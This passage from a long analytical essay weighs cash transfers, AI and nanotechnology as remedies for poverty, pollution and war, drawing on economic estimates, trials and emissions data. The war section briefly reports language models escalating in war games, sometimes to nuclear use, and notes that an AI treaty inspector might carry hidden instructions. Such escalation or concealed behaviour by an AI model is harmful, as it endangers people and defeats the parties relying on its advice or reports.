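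There is good evidence that cash works, though most of it comes from small programmes. *End of extreme poverty* (Kharas, Faye and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 72 programmes in 34 countries, which found that, on average, cash without conditions raised consumption, income and school enrolment and did not discourage work. In Kenya, payments worth about 15% of the local economy hardly raised prices. Nobody has tried this across a whole poor country, so Kharas and colleagues propose a five-year trial costing about $1 billion a year. Michael Faye runs GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, and Paul Niehaus, one of Sahoo's co-authors, helped to found it, so neither is neutral. However, the cost estimate uses public survey data that other economists can check.

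If the remedy is known and affordable, a lack of intelligence can't be the obstacle. A superintelligence could advise rich countries to spend 0.28% of the world's GDP on the poor, as economists already have. Making rich countries richer might not help either. In 2005, the UN Millennium Project estimated that these countries could meet a broad set of development goals by raising aid from 0.25% of their national income to 0.54% by 2015. Their economies grew, but in 2015 they gave only about 0.3%.

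This is a serious objection, but cash has limits too. Donors would have to pay every year for as long as people's earnings stayed low. Kharas and colleagues also acknowledge that cash does not provide roads, clinic staff or trained teachers.

If officials knew exactly what every household lived on, the bill for the 34 countries would fall by three-quarters, to about $53 billion. AI might achieve part of that saving by finding signs of poverty in satellite images or phone records. So far, though, the images have not improved on household data. In Togo, Sahoo and colleagues found that using images instead of household data raised the cost of the payments by 18%. Getting close to the full saving would also require governments to monitor what everyone buys, which many people would reasonably refuse.

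### Could poor countries grow by 20% a year?

Amodei hopes AI will raise earnings for good, which cash can't do. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he contrasts GDP of about $2,000 per person in sub-Saharan Africa with $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual economic growth in the developing world once powerful AI exists. Half of that would come from better economic decisions, made with the help of "AI finance ministers and central bankers", and half from new technologies that spread through ordinary trade, as mobile phones did in Africa.

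The table starts from $2,000 per person. The last two columns assume that the population grows by 2.5% a year, roughly the current rate in sub-Saharan Africa.

| Yearly growth of the economy | Income per person after ten years, steady population | Years to reach $12,400 | Income per person after ten years, growing population | Years to reach $12,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12,400 | 10 | $9,700 | 12 |
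| 10% | $5,200 | 19 | $4,100 | 26 |
| 4% | $3,000 | 47 | $2,300 | 126 |

Amodei expects 20% annual growth to bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person, about $13,000, in 5 to 10 years. If the population stayed the same size, income per person would nearly reach that level in ten years but would be only about $5,000 after five. Population growth matters more when the economy grows slowly, because it cancels more than half of the gain.

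Apart from small countries that struck oil, such as Guyana, no country has grown by 20% a year for long. An essay from the Hoover Institution lists only 11 economies that grew by more than 7% a year for at least 25 years, eight of them in Asia. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dismiss forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. They point out that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6% a year. Poor countries have more room to grow than rich ones, though, because they can copy what others have invented.

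Amodei also seems to count some of the growth twice. He bases the 10% for better decisions on several East Asian economies in the late twentieth century, where planners encouraged exports. But those economies also grew by importing machines and methods from abroad, so their 10% already included much of the growth from technology that he adds as a second 10%.

He is less confident in AI's ability to produce growth than in its ability to invent things, because economies depend so much on how people behave. Corruption, for example, makes countries poorer, and poverty leads to more corruption. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, or that governments should let it, and he stresses that 20% is a goal, not what will happen by default.

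Better decisions seem a less likely source of the growth than new technology. Finance ministers in poor countries already get plenty of competent advice, and officials who take bribes for import licences don't do so for lack of advice. New technology can spread without a minister's help. According to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India*, Amodei thinks India could gain even more than rich countries because it already has so much technical talent.

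### What trials in poor countries have found

People in poor countries have adopted AI quickly. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* reports a survey of six developing economies in which one in five small firms used AI chatbots, mostly to look things up, write and translate. It is harder to find out whether this makes anyone less poor, but a few careful trials provide some evidence.

Two of them concern schools. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* describes a six-week trial of an after-school programme for first-year senior secondary students in Edo State, Nigeria. The World Bank ran the programme and chose at random which students could join. They practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations more than those of the other students, enough to move an average student ahead of about 59% of the class.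 The other students had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional hours of study rather than the chatbot.

In Ghana, Owen Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a maths tutor that works through text messages on cheap phones. Of about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools, some used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week for eight months. Those pupils gained nearly a year's worth of extra learning, at a cost the World Bank estimates to be as little as $5 per pupil. This trial has the same weakness, since only the pupils with Rori had extra lessons, but few education programmes teach as much at that price.

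It would take years for these gains to affect poverty. Economists usually find that an extra year of school raises a person's earnings by about a tenth. If a year's worth of learning from a chatbot did the same, someone who would have lived on $2.50 a day would instead have $2.75. That would be an excellent return on $5, but the person would still be below the poverty line.

AI business advice had mixed results in a study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4, which they could question over WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide. On average, the assistant made no difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better with it, while struggling owners did about 8% worse, apparently because the struggling owners asked about harder problems. If that pattern held widely, AI advice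 would help the better-off among the poor and hurt the rest. A current model would probably give better answers than GPT-4, but even a good plan may be useless to a shopkeeper who can't afford to carry it out.

The medical evidence is more encouraging. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in Nairobi, studied a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, some to clinicians who had the tool and some to clinicians who didn't. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. However, patients were about as likely to feel better either way. OpenAI also had an interest in the result.

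Some AI tools work less well in poorer countries than in rich ones. The World Bank describes a medical AI system in Nigeria that ordered too many laboratory tests because its training data came from rich countries. The Bank also found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure whether patients or services benefit.

Most of the world's extremely poor people live in the countryside, and AI could raise their earnings soonest through farming. A weather forecast can help a farmer decide when to plant this season, while an AI tutor's pupils may not start work for years. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved small farmers as much as $560 each, according to the World Bank. Most farmers presumably saved less, but $560 is about half a year's income for someone on $3 a day.

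### The factory route out of poverty

South Korea, Taiwan and China became richer by moving people from farms into factories that made goods for export. The work needed little schooling and paid more than farming. Low wages kept the goods cheap enough to attract foreign buyers, and local companies gradually learned to make more complicated things. Automation threatens this route because it makes low wages less of an advantage.

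Suppose a shirt costs $10 to make in a rich country, of which $6 is wages. In a country where wages are a tenth as high, the same shirt costs $4.60. The saving of $5.40 easily covers the shipping. Now suppose robots do 90% of the sewing and cost the same everywhere. Wages fall to 60 cents per shirt in the rich country and 6 cents in the poor one, so moving the factory saves only 54 cents per shirt, and the company has little reason to move.

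This has not happened to clothing yet, because robots still handle soft cloth badly. But the economist Dani Rodrik showed in 2016 that countries developing more recently have started to lose factory jobs at much lower incomes than the early industrialisers did. Amodei also says automation is a danger for countries that have not yet industrialised, and leaves the solution to economists and policymakers.

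Poor countries could sell services abroad instead of relying on factories, but AI threatens that option too. The World Bank warns that they could lose call-centre work and entry-level jobs in software and finance, which have been a route into the middle class. It still sees fairly little risk to existing jobs in these countries. Its press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk in developing countries, compared with 14.2% in rich ones. The foreword to the full report gives higher figures, under a tenth for developing countries and over a third for rich ones.

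These figures are reassuring mainly because poor countries have so few office jobs to lose. Counts of jobs at risk today leave out people who could lose the chance of ever getting such a job, such as a farmer's daughter in Malawi who might otherwise have worked in a call centre. The future of poverty depends more on people like her than on most of the workers who are counted.

The ownership of AI could make this worse. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, control the best models and the chips and data centres they run on. If an AI system replaced a thousand call-centre workers in Manila, the workers would no longer have those wages to spend in local shops. Some of the money would go to foreign shareholders and some to the call centre's customers, who are also mostly abroad, so the Philippines could not easily tax it.

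### Would very cheap goods end poverty?

Nanofactories would help the poor by making the things they buy much cheaper. Rintamaki estimated that everything except food might become ten times cheaper to make. This would help a very poor family less than it sounds, because such a family spends most of its money on food.

Suppose such a family spends 60% of its money on food, 25% on manufactured goods and 15% on rent, fares and school fees. If manufactured goods became ten times cheaper, the family's usual purchases would cost 22.5% less, equivalent to a 29% rise in income. Someone on $2 a day would live as if on $2.58. Even if the goods were free, the figure would be $2.67, still well below $3.

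Cheap tools could do much more. A village nanofactory could make water pumps, solar panels and greenhouses, which would help farmers grow and sell more. It could also supply places that lorries rarely reach. Drexler has suggested growing crops in enclosed spaces, which today costs far too much for most poor farmers. However, good land and teachers would still be scarce.

Umbrello and Baum expected only modest gains in wealth because they thought most people would already be well off by then, and an extra dollar is worth less to the well-off. They also cited research suggesting that material conditions account for at most about a tenth of a person's happiness.

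The first of these arguments is weaker now than it was in 2018, when Umbrello and Baum could point to a steady fall in global poverty. The poverty rate has hardly changed since 2019. The research on happiness may be sound for people who have enough to eat, but it matters little to people who can't feed their children. If money matters less as people get richer, an extra dollar should help the poor most. On a common assumption among economists, it does 50 times as much good for someone living on $2 a day as for someone living on $100. Nanotechnology could therefore do a lot of good if its benefits reached the poor.

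Umbrello and Baum also worry that nanofactories might not reduce poverty in practice. Companies might charge high licence fees for nanofactories or their designs, even though a nanofactory could copy itself very cheaply. People might also lose their jobs and have no part in the new economy. A garment worker in Bangladesh who loses a $4-a-day wage gains little from a shirt that costs 50 cents. Nanofactories would close off the route out of poverty through factory work more completely than robots would, since any country with a nanofactory could make its own shirts.

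### Do the same worries apply to AI?

Much of what AI produces will go to people who are already comfortable. A better film recommendation or a quicker legal memo adds little to human welfare compared with a good harvest in Niger. But AI can also supply expert help, which poor people lack more than rich people do. A chatbot that is slightly worse than a good doctor might be extremely valuable in a village with no doctor, even though it is of little use in Boston.

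Licence fees look like less of a problem for AI than for nanotechnology. Several companies compete to sell AI, and others give their models away for anyone to download and adapt. That competition helps explain how an AI tutor can cost $5 a year. Nanofactories would probably face stricter rules, so fewer companies might be allowed to sell them. Competition in AI could still end if one company got far ahead.

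Job losses are at least as big a worry with AI as with nanofactories. In a poor country, today's AI threatens fairly few jobs, and a nanofactory would threaten mainly factory work. Advanced AI with good robots could eventually do all of those jobs and farm work too. People with no land or savings would then have nothing to sell, and only a share of the owners' income could keep them out of poverty.

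Over the next ten years, cash transfers would do more against extreme poverty than AI, nanotechnology or better crops. People know how to deliver them, and the cost is small, at 0.28% of GDP, although some donors who can afford it may be unwilling to pay. AI ranks second over that period, mainly through forecasts for farmers and help for teachers and nurses. By 2050 it could overtake cash transfers if it raises earnings faster than it reduces job opportunities. It ranks well ahead of nanotechnology, which would have to be developed first and would then lower the price of goods more than it raised wages.

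Governments that want their poorest citizens to gain from AI have a good reason to build cash programmes now. The payment systems and lists of recipients would take years to set up, and starting now would help have them ready if AI made the world much richer but left many people without work. If AI made the world economy 10% larger, less than 3% of the gain would cover the $304 billion a year.

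## Which route would do most against pollution and climate change?

Tackling pollution and climate change involves three tasks: stopping emissions of harmful gases and smoke, removing carbon dioxide (CO₂) already in the air, and protecting the forests and other habitats that farming and industry destroy. Wind and solar power are already cheap and spreading quickly, so AI and nanotechnology face stronger competition here than in most of the other problems and have to be judged by what they would add.

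### How much pollution is there?

Fossil fuels and cement will release about 38.2 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), an annual count by more than 90 institutions. Deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use bring the total to a record 43.3 billion tonnes. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, estimates that people can emit another 1,035 billion tonnes before warming passes 2 °C. At the present rate, that would take 24 years, and reaching the limit for 1.5 °C would take less than four.

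Air pollution kills people more directly than climate change does. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight of all deaths. Outdoor fine particles contributed to 4.9 million of them, smoke inside homes to 2.8 million and ozone to 470,000, with some overlap. Estimates vary with how much harm researchers attribute to a given amount of pollution. Euronews' *Countries failing air quality targets could save 9 million lives* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting that meeting air quality targets would save 9 million lives a year.

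| Task | Size of the problem | What people do about it now |
|---|---|---|
| Stop emitting | 38.2 billion tonnes of fossil CO₂ in 2026 | wind and solar avoided about 3.7 billion tonnes in 2025 |
| Remove CO₂ | 54% more CO₂ in the air than before industry | new removal methods take out about 2 million tonnes a year |
| Protect habitats | permanent deforestation releases 3.8 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year | new forests offset about half of that |

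The Global Carbon Budget expresses the amount in the second row as less than 30 minutes of the world's yearly fossil emissions.

### What wind and solar have already done

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated how much higher emissions would have been if wind and solar power had stopped growing in 2005 (*What if the world hadn't built wind and solar?*, 2026). He held each country's wind and solar output at its 2005 level and filled the gap with that country's own mix of coal, gas and oil. Emissions from electricity in 2025 would have been 28% higher, at 16.9 billion tonnes instead of 13.2 billion. Over twenty years, wind and solar avoided about 23 billion tonnes of emissions. The figure would be 15 billion if gas had filled the whole gap and 30 billion if coal had.

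Demand for electricity has risen by 75% since 2005, and generation from fossil fuels has risen by about 50%. Sceptics cite the growth in fossil generation as evidence that renewables have only been added to fossil fuels, but some source had to meet the extra demand. In 2025, new wind and solar power covered 99% of that year's growth in demand. Hausfather's estimate assumes that people would have used as much electricity without cheap solar power. If it encouraged some of them to use more, it avoided somewhat less CO₂ than he calculates.

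Clean technology helps explain why emissions have almost stopped growing, but it does not fully explain the fall expected this year. CSIRO reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes more in 2026 than in 2025, offsetting two-thirds of what rising demand would have added. Emissions would still have risen by about 0.25 billion tonnes. They are instead expected to fall by about 0.15 billion, and Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes this largely to the conflict in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and reduced oil use. The forecast ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions may not fall at all.

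Still, no speculative technology comes close to this record. *Wind and Solar Avoid 65x More CO2 than Carbon Capture* (Brezden, 2026) reports that wind and solar avoided at least 65 times as much CO₂ in 2025 as all existing carbon capture plants could trap in a year. The solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles that China exports in 2026 will avoid as much CO₂ as Brazil emits in a year, according to *China’s clean-tech exports in 2026 to avoid as much CO2 as Brazil* (Myllyvirta, 2026). Over the past decade, 40 countries that together produce about a quarter of fossil emissions have cut their fossil emissions while their economies grew.

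### Umbrello and Baum's case for nanotechnology

In 2018, Umbrello and Baum thought nanotechnology's largest benefit might be to the environment. Climate change was already driving people from their homes, and Umbrello and Baum feared it could cancel out the gains from economic growth and make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable. They also worried that slow progress on emissions was tempting people towards remedies that could be even riskier.

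They expected nanofactories to help in two main ways. First, nanofactories would make solar cells much cheaper by building efficient ones from abundant elements such as iron and sulphur instead of rare ones such as gallium and indium. Solar power would then replace fossil fuels. Second, cheap solar power would run machines that take CO₂ out of the air (direct air capture), removing much of what fossil fuels had already emitted.

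The argument about solar cells rests on Umbrello and Baum's outdated claim that solar power cannot yet compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that electricity from new large solar farms cost an average of 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about a tenth of the 2010 price. It also found that 91% of the large renewable projects completed that year produced power more cheaply than any new fossil-fuel plant could. Nearly all of today's panels use silicon, which is abundant, and contain almost no gallium or indium.

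Batteries have become cheap too. The average lithium-ion battery pack cost $108 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, and packs for power grids averaged $70, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. Ember, an energy research group, calculated in December 2025 that storing half of a solar farm's daytime output for use at night would raise the cost of its electricity to about 7.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

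Nanofactories would improve solar power less than Umbrello and Baum supposed. A large solar farm cost about $690 per kilowatt to build in 2024, and the panels accounted for only about $100 of that at Chinese wholesale prices, so free panels would make the farm about a seventh cheaper. Panels that turned twice as much sunlight into electricity would help more, because they would halve the land, frames and labour needed. A nanofactory might also make the frames and cables, but somebody would still have to connect the farm to the grid.

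The case for carbon removal has held up better, because direct air capture is still very expensive. Umbrello and Baum cite an estimate that building enough machines would take an industry no larger than car manufacturing, and that running them would use about 1% of the world's energy. Today's machines need roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours of heat and electricity to capture a tonne of carbon dioxide, so 1% of the world's energy would capture a little under a billion tonnes a year, about 2% of what people emit.

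Separating a tonne of CO₂ from air physically requires at least about 120 kilowatt-hours, a sixteenth of what today's machines use. Filters with precisely placed atoms might get closer to this limit than any ordinary material. Even machines that reached it would need about 3% of the world's energy to capture a year's fossil emissions, so it would still be easier not to emit the CO₂.

### What AI has contributed

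The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has produced the most thorough estimate of AI's effect on emissions. Its *AI and climate change* estimates that existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports the agency's broader estimate as about 5% of energy-related emissions.

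Most of AI's contribution would come from running existing equipment better. AI can save about 10% of the energy that a building's heating and cooling systems use, and 5–10% of a vehicle's fuel through better routes and driving. In cement plants, a better mix of fuels can improve efficiency by more than 2%. The IEA's *Artificial intelligence* adds that AI could free up 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines, which would help because new wind and solar farms often wait years for a connection. e-mc2.gr's *AI Surge Could Mean Grid Strain or Gain, Depending on Policy* cites an IEA estimate that using AI to locate faults can shorten power cuts by 30 to 50%.

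These figures come from a model, and the IEA warns that there is "no momentum" to ensure that companies adopt the tools. Even if they all did, the 1.4 billion tonnes avoided in 2035 would be less than 40% of what wind and solar power avoided in 2025.

Weather forecasting offers firmer evidence, because forecasters can check their predictions against the weather. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its conventional one. The centre found that the AI model was up to 20% more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Better forecasts help grid operators predict how much wind and sunshine to expect tomorrow, so they can keep fewer gas plants running in reserve.

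Results in materials and fusion are less advanced. In January 2025, Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a specialised AI system that proposes new crystals with chosen properties. They asked it for a crystal with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and colleagues who made the proposed crystal in a laboratory measured 169. That is impressive for a first attempt, but it was one material with one target property, and a battery material has to meet many requirements at once.

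Fusion reactors have to hold extremely hot gas steady with magnets. In 2024, a Princeton-led team reported that an AI controller could predict one kind of instability 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the reactor to avoid it. In 2025, researchers at Princeton's plasma laboratory used AI to shorten a calculation of where heat would strike a reactor's walls from about half an hour to a few milliseconds. Both results remove obstacles to fusion power, but they have not reduced emissions because no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

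### Does AI save more than it emits?

AI runs in data centres, which used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* forecasts that their consumption will double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 and that their CO₂ emissions will rise by 70% (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). By then, natural gas is expected to supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres, while coal is expected to supply nearly half for AI data centres in China. Renewables are expected to supply about 70% for data centres in the European Union.

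The IEA earlier estimated that data centres emit around 180 million tonnes a year, about 0.5% of global emissions from burning fuel. A 70% rise would bring that to roughly 300 million tonnes. IEA authors writing in the Italian journal RiEnergia expect up to 500 million in 2035 if AI spreads rapidly. They think people overstate both the risk that AI will greatly worsen climate change and the hope that AI alone will solve it.

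Nobody knows whether AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. The potential saving of 1.4 billion tonnes is about three times what data centres would emit in 2035 in the IEA's fast-growth scenario, so companies would have to achieve about a third of it to offset those emissions. Offsetting AI's share alone would take slightly less, because data centres also store photographs and stream films. But the IEA points out that some savings could disappear, for instance if people switch from trains to driverless cars.

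The IEA's estimate leaves out breakthrough discoveries, which people who rank AI first mostly have in mind. Such a discovery would be useful in cement production, because more than half of cement's emissions come from limestone, which gives off CO₂ when heated. A cement plant would therefore still pollute if it ran on solar power. An AI that invented an equally strong and cheaper cement without limestone could eliminate most of those emissions, though builders would want years of evidence that it did not crack.

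Cleaning up electricity and cars seldom requires a new invention. The Energy Transitions Commission, a group of business and energy leaders, argues in its *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* that the difficulty now is carrying out the transition quickly enough. It expects about 2.5 °C of warming on current trends, even though solar power, batteries and electric vehicles keep exceeding forecasts. AI might help by designing grid connections and completing permit applications faster, and robots could eventually do much of the building.

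### Why don't polluters stop?

People who burn coal do not pay for most of the damage it causes. The owner of a power station receives all the money from selling the electricity, while people downwind breathe the smoke and the warming affects people all over the world. Economists call this an externality, and it is the main reason to doubt that any invention will end pollution. A cleaner technology won't replace a dirty one that is still cheaper for the person choosing between them.

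Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and clean electricity, including storage, costs 8. A power company will build the coal plant. Coal produces about a kilogram of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, so a charge of just over $10 per tonne of CO₂ would make coal the more expensive choice. An invention that brought clean power below 7 cents would have the same effect without the charge, and would work even in countries whose governments don't care about the climate.

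This is already happening with new power stations and cars. ETC expects electric vehicles to make up more than a quarter of new car sales in 2026. It finds that progress is quick only where clean options already make economic sense. Inventors therefore have a good answer to the objection, which is the strongest reason to hope that AI or nanotechnology could do a lot for the climate.

Existing coal plants are harder to replace. Once a company has built one, it pays only for fuel, staff and repairs. If those come to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, clean power at 5 cents is cheap enough to prevent a new coal plant but not to close the old one. Closing it would take clean power below 3 cents or a carbon charge above $20 a tonne. ETC considers closing old coal plants in Asia one of the main tasks left, and reports that China and India are increasingly copying Europe's carbon prices.

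Carbon removal can never pass the test by itself, because it always costs a polluter nothing to leave the carbon in the air. Climate scientists estimate that each trillion tonnes of CO₂ warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so reversing a tenth of a degree would require removing roughly 220 billion tonnes. Direct air capture now costs several hundred dollars a tonne or more. If nanofactories cut that to $10, the total would be $2.2 trillion. Rich countries could afford this over a few decades, but they would have to agree on who paid. Umbrello and Baum suggest that nanotechnology "might effectively solve the climate change problem", but that would require someone to pay for the removal.

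The objection does not apply to smoke inside homes, because the family that makes the smoke also breathes it. Families who cook over wood or dung mostly do so because they can't afford gas or electricity. Cheaper electric stoves, a more reliable power supply or more money would help them, and none of these requires a superintelligence. The objection does apply to outdoor smoke, but governments can control that with old technology if they want to. China reduced fine particles by about 40% in the decade after 2013, largely by requiring filters on power stations and factories and restricting the burning of coal.

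### Forests and cattle

Incentives are worst for habitats. Suppose a farmer can make a hectare of rainforest worth $1,000 more by clearing it for cattle, and burning the trees releases 400 tonnes of CO₂. If each tonne does only $10 of harm, clearing the hectare does $4,000 of harm, but the farmer still gains $1,000. Many governments make this worse by subsidising destructive farming and fishing. Carbon Brief's *Analysis* page reported in July 2026 that 84% of nations had missed a deadline merely to identify subsidies that harm nature.

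Better farming technology can help or harm the environment. If every farm doubled its yield, the world could grow the same food on half the land. But a crop that makes each hectare more profitable also gives farmers a reason to clear more land. Umbrello and Baum admit that nanofactories could also make deforestation and strip mining easier, though they expect people mostly to choose the cleaner uses.

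They think nanotechnology would do less for wildlife than for the climate as long as people want so much meat, because livestock farming is a major cause of habitat loss. They suggest enclosed farms and cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. Cultured meat could compete with beef if it became cheaper and tasted as good. An AI that could program cells would be well suited to this problem, but ranchers would resist, and Italy and several American states have already banned the sale of cultured meat.

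AI's most immediate use in forests is to detect illegal clearing in satellite images. Brazil cut deforestation in the Amazon by more than 80% between 2004 and 2012, partly by using satellite alerts to direct inspectors. Clearing increased again in later years, especially after the government weakened enforcement, although the satellites kept working. AI could make these alerts faster and more accurate, but a government would still have to act on them.

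### The order by 2050

Over the next ten years, existing clean technology would do most to reduce emissions, particularly if governments charged for carbon and connected new solar and wind farms faster. AI comes second, mainly by helping people run grids, buildings and factories better. By 2050, advanced AI could do more than any other new technology if it found cheaper ways to make cement, steel and meat. It would have to find them early, because a cement plant built in 2035 may still be running in 2070.

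Nanotechnology is likely to arrive too late to prevent much of the pollution, but it could still be valuable for removing CO₂. Much of the CO₂ people emit stays in the air for centuries, so a machine invented in 2100 could still remove it. Habitats need protection sooner, because no later invention is likely to restore a rainforest with all the species that lived in it.

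## Could any technology reduce armed conflict?

War is the hardest of the four problems to solve with technology, because both sides can use the same inventions. Malaria parasites can only evolve resistance to a drug, whereas an army can buy, copy or steal the technology its enemy uses. An AI that helps one general find gaps in a defence will therefore probably help the other general too.

### The record year of 2025

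Governments took part in 65 armed conflicts in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's annual summary (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023. Thirteen killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the programme's threshold for a war.

| Kind of violence | Deaths in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Fighting that involved at least one government | about 153,000 |
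| Deliberate attacks on civilians | about 76,500 |
| Fighting between other groups, such as drug cartels | about 14,500 |

The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700 people, according to Rustad (2026) in *Conflict Trends*. Uppsala University's programme puts total deaths for the year at about 244,600, compared with 187,000 in 2024. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) attributes most of the rise to Sudan.

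Malaria kills about two and a half times as many people. But the conflict figures leave out those who die of hunger or disease because a war has destroyed their farms and hospitals. They also don't account for the risk of nuclear war, which could kill more people in a day than all of these conflicts did in a year.

### Why don't enemies make a deal?

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be an agreement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries, North and South, both claim a province worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. If North has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 50 units from a war (60 minus 10) and South can expect 30 (40 minus 10). Any deal that gives North between 50 and 70 units and South the rest is better for both.

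In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon offered three explanations for why rational governments go to war: they hide information and bluff, they can't trust each other's promises, and some of what they dispute is hard to divide. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid progress in AI might affect the risk of war, applies these explanations to AI.

Hidden information can make both sides too confident. Suppose North thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, while South puts its own chance at 50%. Because war would cost each country 10 units, North will insist on at least 70 units and South on at least 40, which together exceed the province's value of 100. Better estimates could prevent this war without being perfect. The two chances add up to 130%, and a deal becomes possible once the total falls below 120%, because war would cost the two countries 20 units combined.

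AI could help by analysing satellite pictures, supply records and past battles. In February 2022, many experts, and apparently Russia's leaders, expected Russia to take Kyiv within days. A good model might have shown those leaders that a quick victory was unlikely, if their officers had given it honest reports.

Governments often have good reasons to mislead each other. A weak country may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and a strong one may hide a new weapon so that its enemy doesn't prepare for it. Both could use AI to produce decoys and false messages. AI also makes strength harder to judge, since two drones can look identical even when one has much better software. Satellites also can't show how many deaths a country will accept before it gives up.

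Leaders may also ask AI for advice, which may be bad. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, expects AI to affect how leaders decide to go to war as well as how armies fight. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries in war games. All five sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are far out of date, but a government would need good evidence that newer ones were less likely to escalate before relying on their advice.

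### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even when both sides know the facts, one may fear what the other will do later. Suppose South is about to get a weapon that would raise its chance of winning from 40% to 90%. North can expect 50 units from fighting now, but once South has the weapon, North can get at most 20. South could promise to let North keep 55 units forever, and both would be better off than if they fought now. But North cannot make South keep that promise, so it may attack first.

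AI could make some arms-control promises easier to check. Software could search new satellite images every day for signs of a banned weapons factory. An AI inspector might examine a secret site and report only whether it violates the treaty. Both governments would first have to be confident that the inspector had no hidden instructions, and researchers can't yet reliably check a large model for those.

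Some weapons are also much harder to inspect than others. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) gives the example of the treaty that bans biological weapons. Negotiators spent a decade designing inspections for it, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Inspection is difficult partly because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment. A treaty on military AI would have a similar problem because people can copy a program in secret, though the huge data centres used to train the best models are easier to find.

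An AI that only monitored a peace agreement also could not punish the broken promises it detected, or protect people who had disarmed. This matters most in civil wars, and most of the 65 conflicts are inside a single country. Rebels who hand in their weapons have to trust a government that was recently trying to kill them. Researchers have generally found that peace lasts longer where United Nations peacekeepers are present, partly because the peacekeepers can protect people who have disarmed.

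### Things that are hard to divide

Two peoples may want the same holy city and refuse to divide it. Fearon doubted that such disputes explain many wars, because governments can usually offer something else in exchange. Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967. Egypt wanted it back, but Israel feared Egyptian tanks near its border. Under their 1979 peace treaty, Egypt recovered all of the land and agreed to keep most of its army out of much of it. An AI could search thousands of such combinations of terms, including some that tired negotiators might miss. If AI also made countries richer, they would have more to offer as compensation.

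Compensation can backfire, however. In 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues published a study of Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Among people who considered the disputed land or rights sacred, adding money to a proposed deal increased opposition. Opposition fell when the deal included a painful symbolic concession from the other side, such as giving up a sacred claim of its own. An AI could suggest such a concession, but a political leader would have to make it and withstand the reaction at home.

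### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment on AI as a mediator tested the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people can reach agreement by reasoning together. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2024. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part, mostly in groups of about five, and discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

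1. Each person privately wrote down an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view.
3. Another model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used the predictions to choose the one with the broadest support.
4. The members criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

Some participants also acted as mediators and wrote statements from the same opinions. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups had risen by about eight percentage points by the end of the process. The revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's views.

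A 56% preference is narrow, and the human mediators were not professionals. The participants had no armies and had not lost relatives to each other. They also had little reason to lie to the machine, whereas a government at war might exaggerate its minimum demands to get a better compromise. The experiment is therefore better evidence about disagreements between citizens than about war.

Later projects have involved more people but similar kinds of disagreement. In 2025, Google's Jigsaw unit helped run an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, where nearly 8,000 residents proposed and voted on ideas for the area's future. AI summarised the results, and many of the proposals had very broad support.

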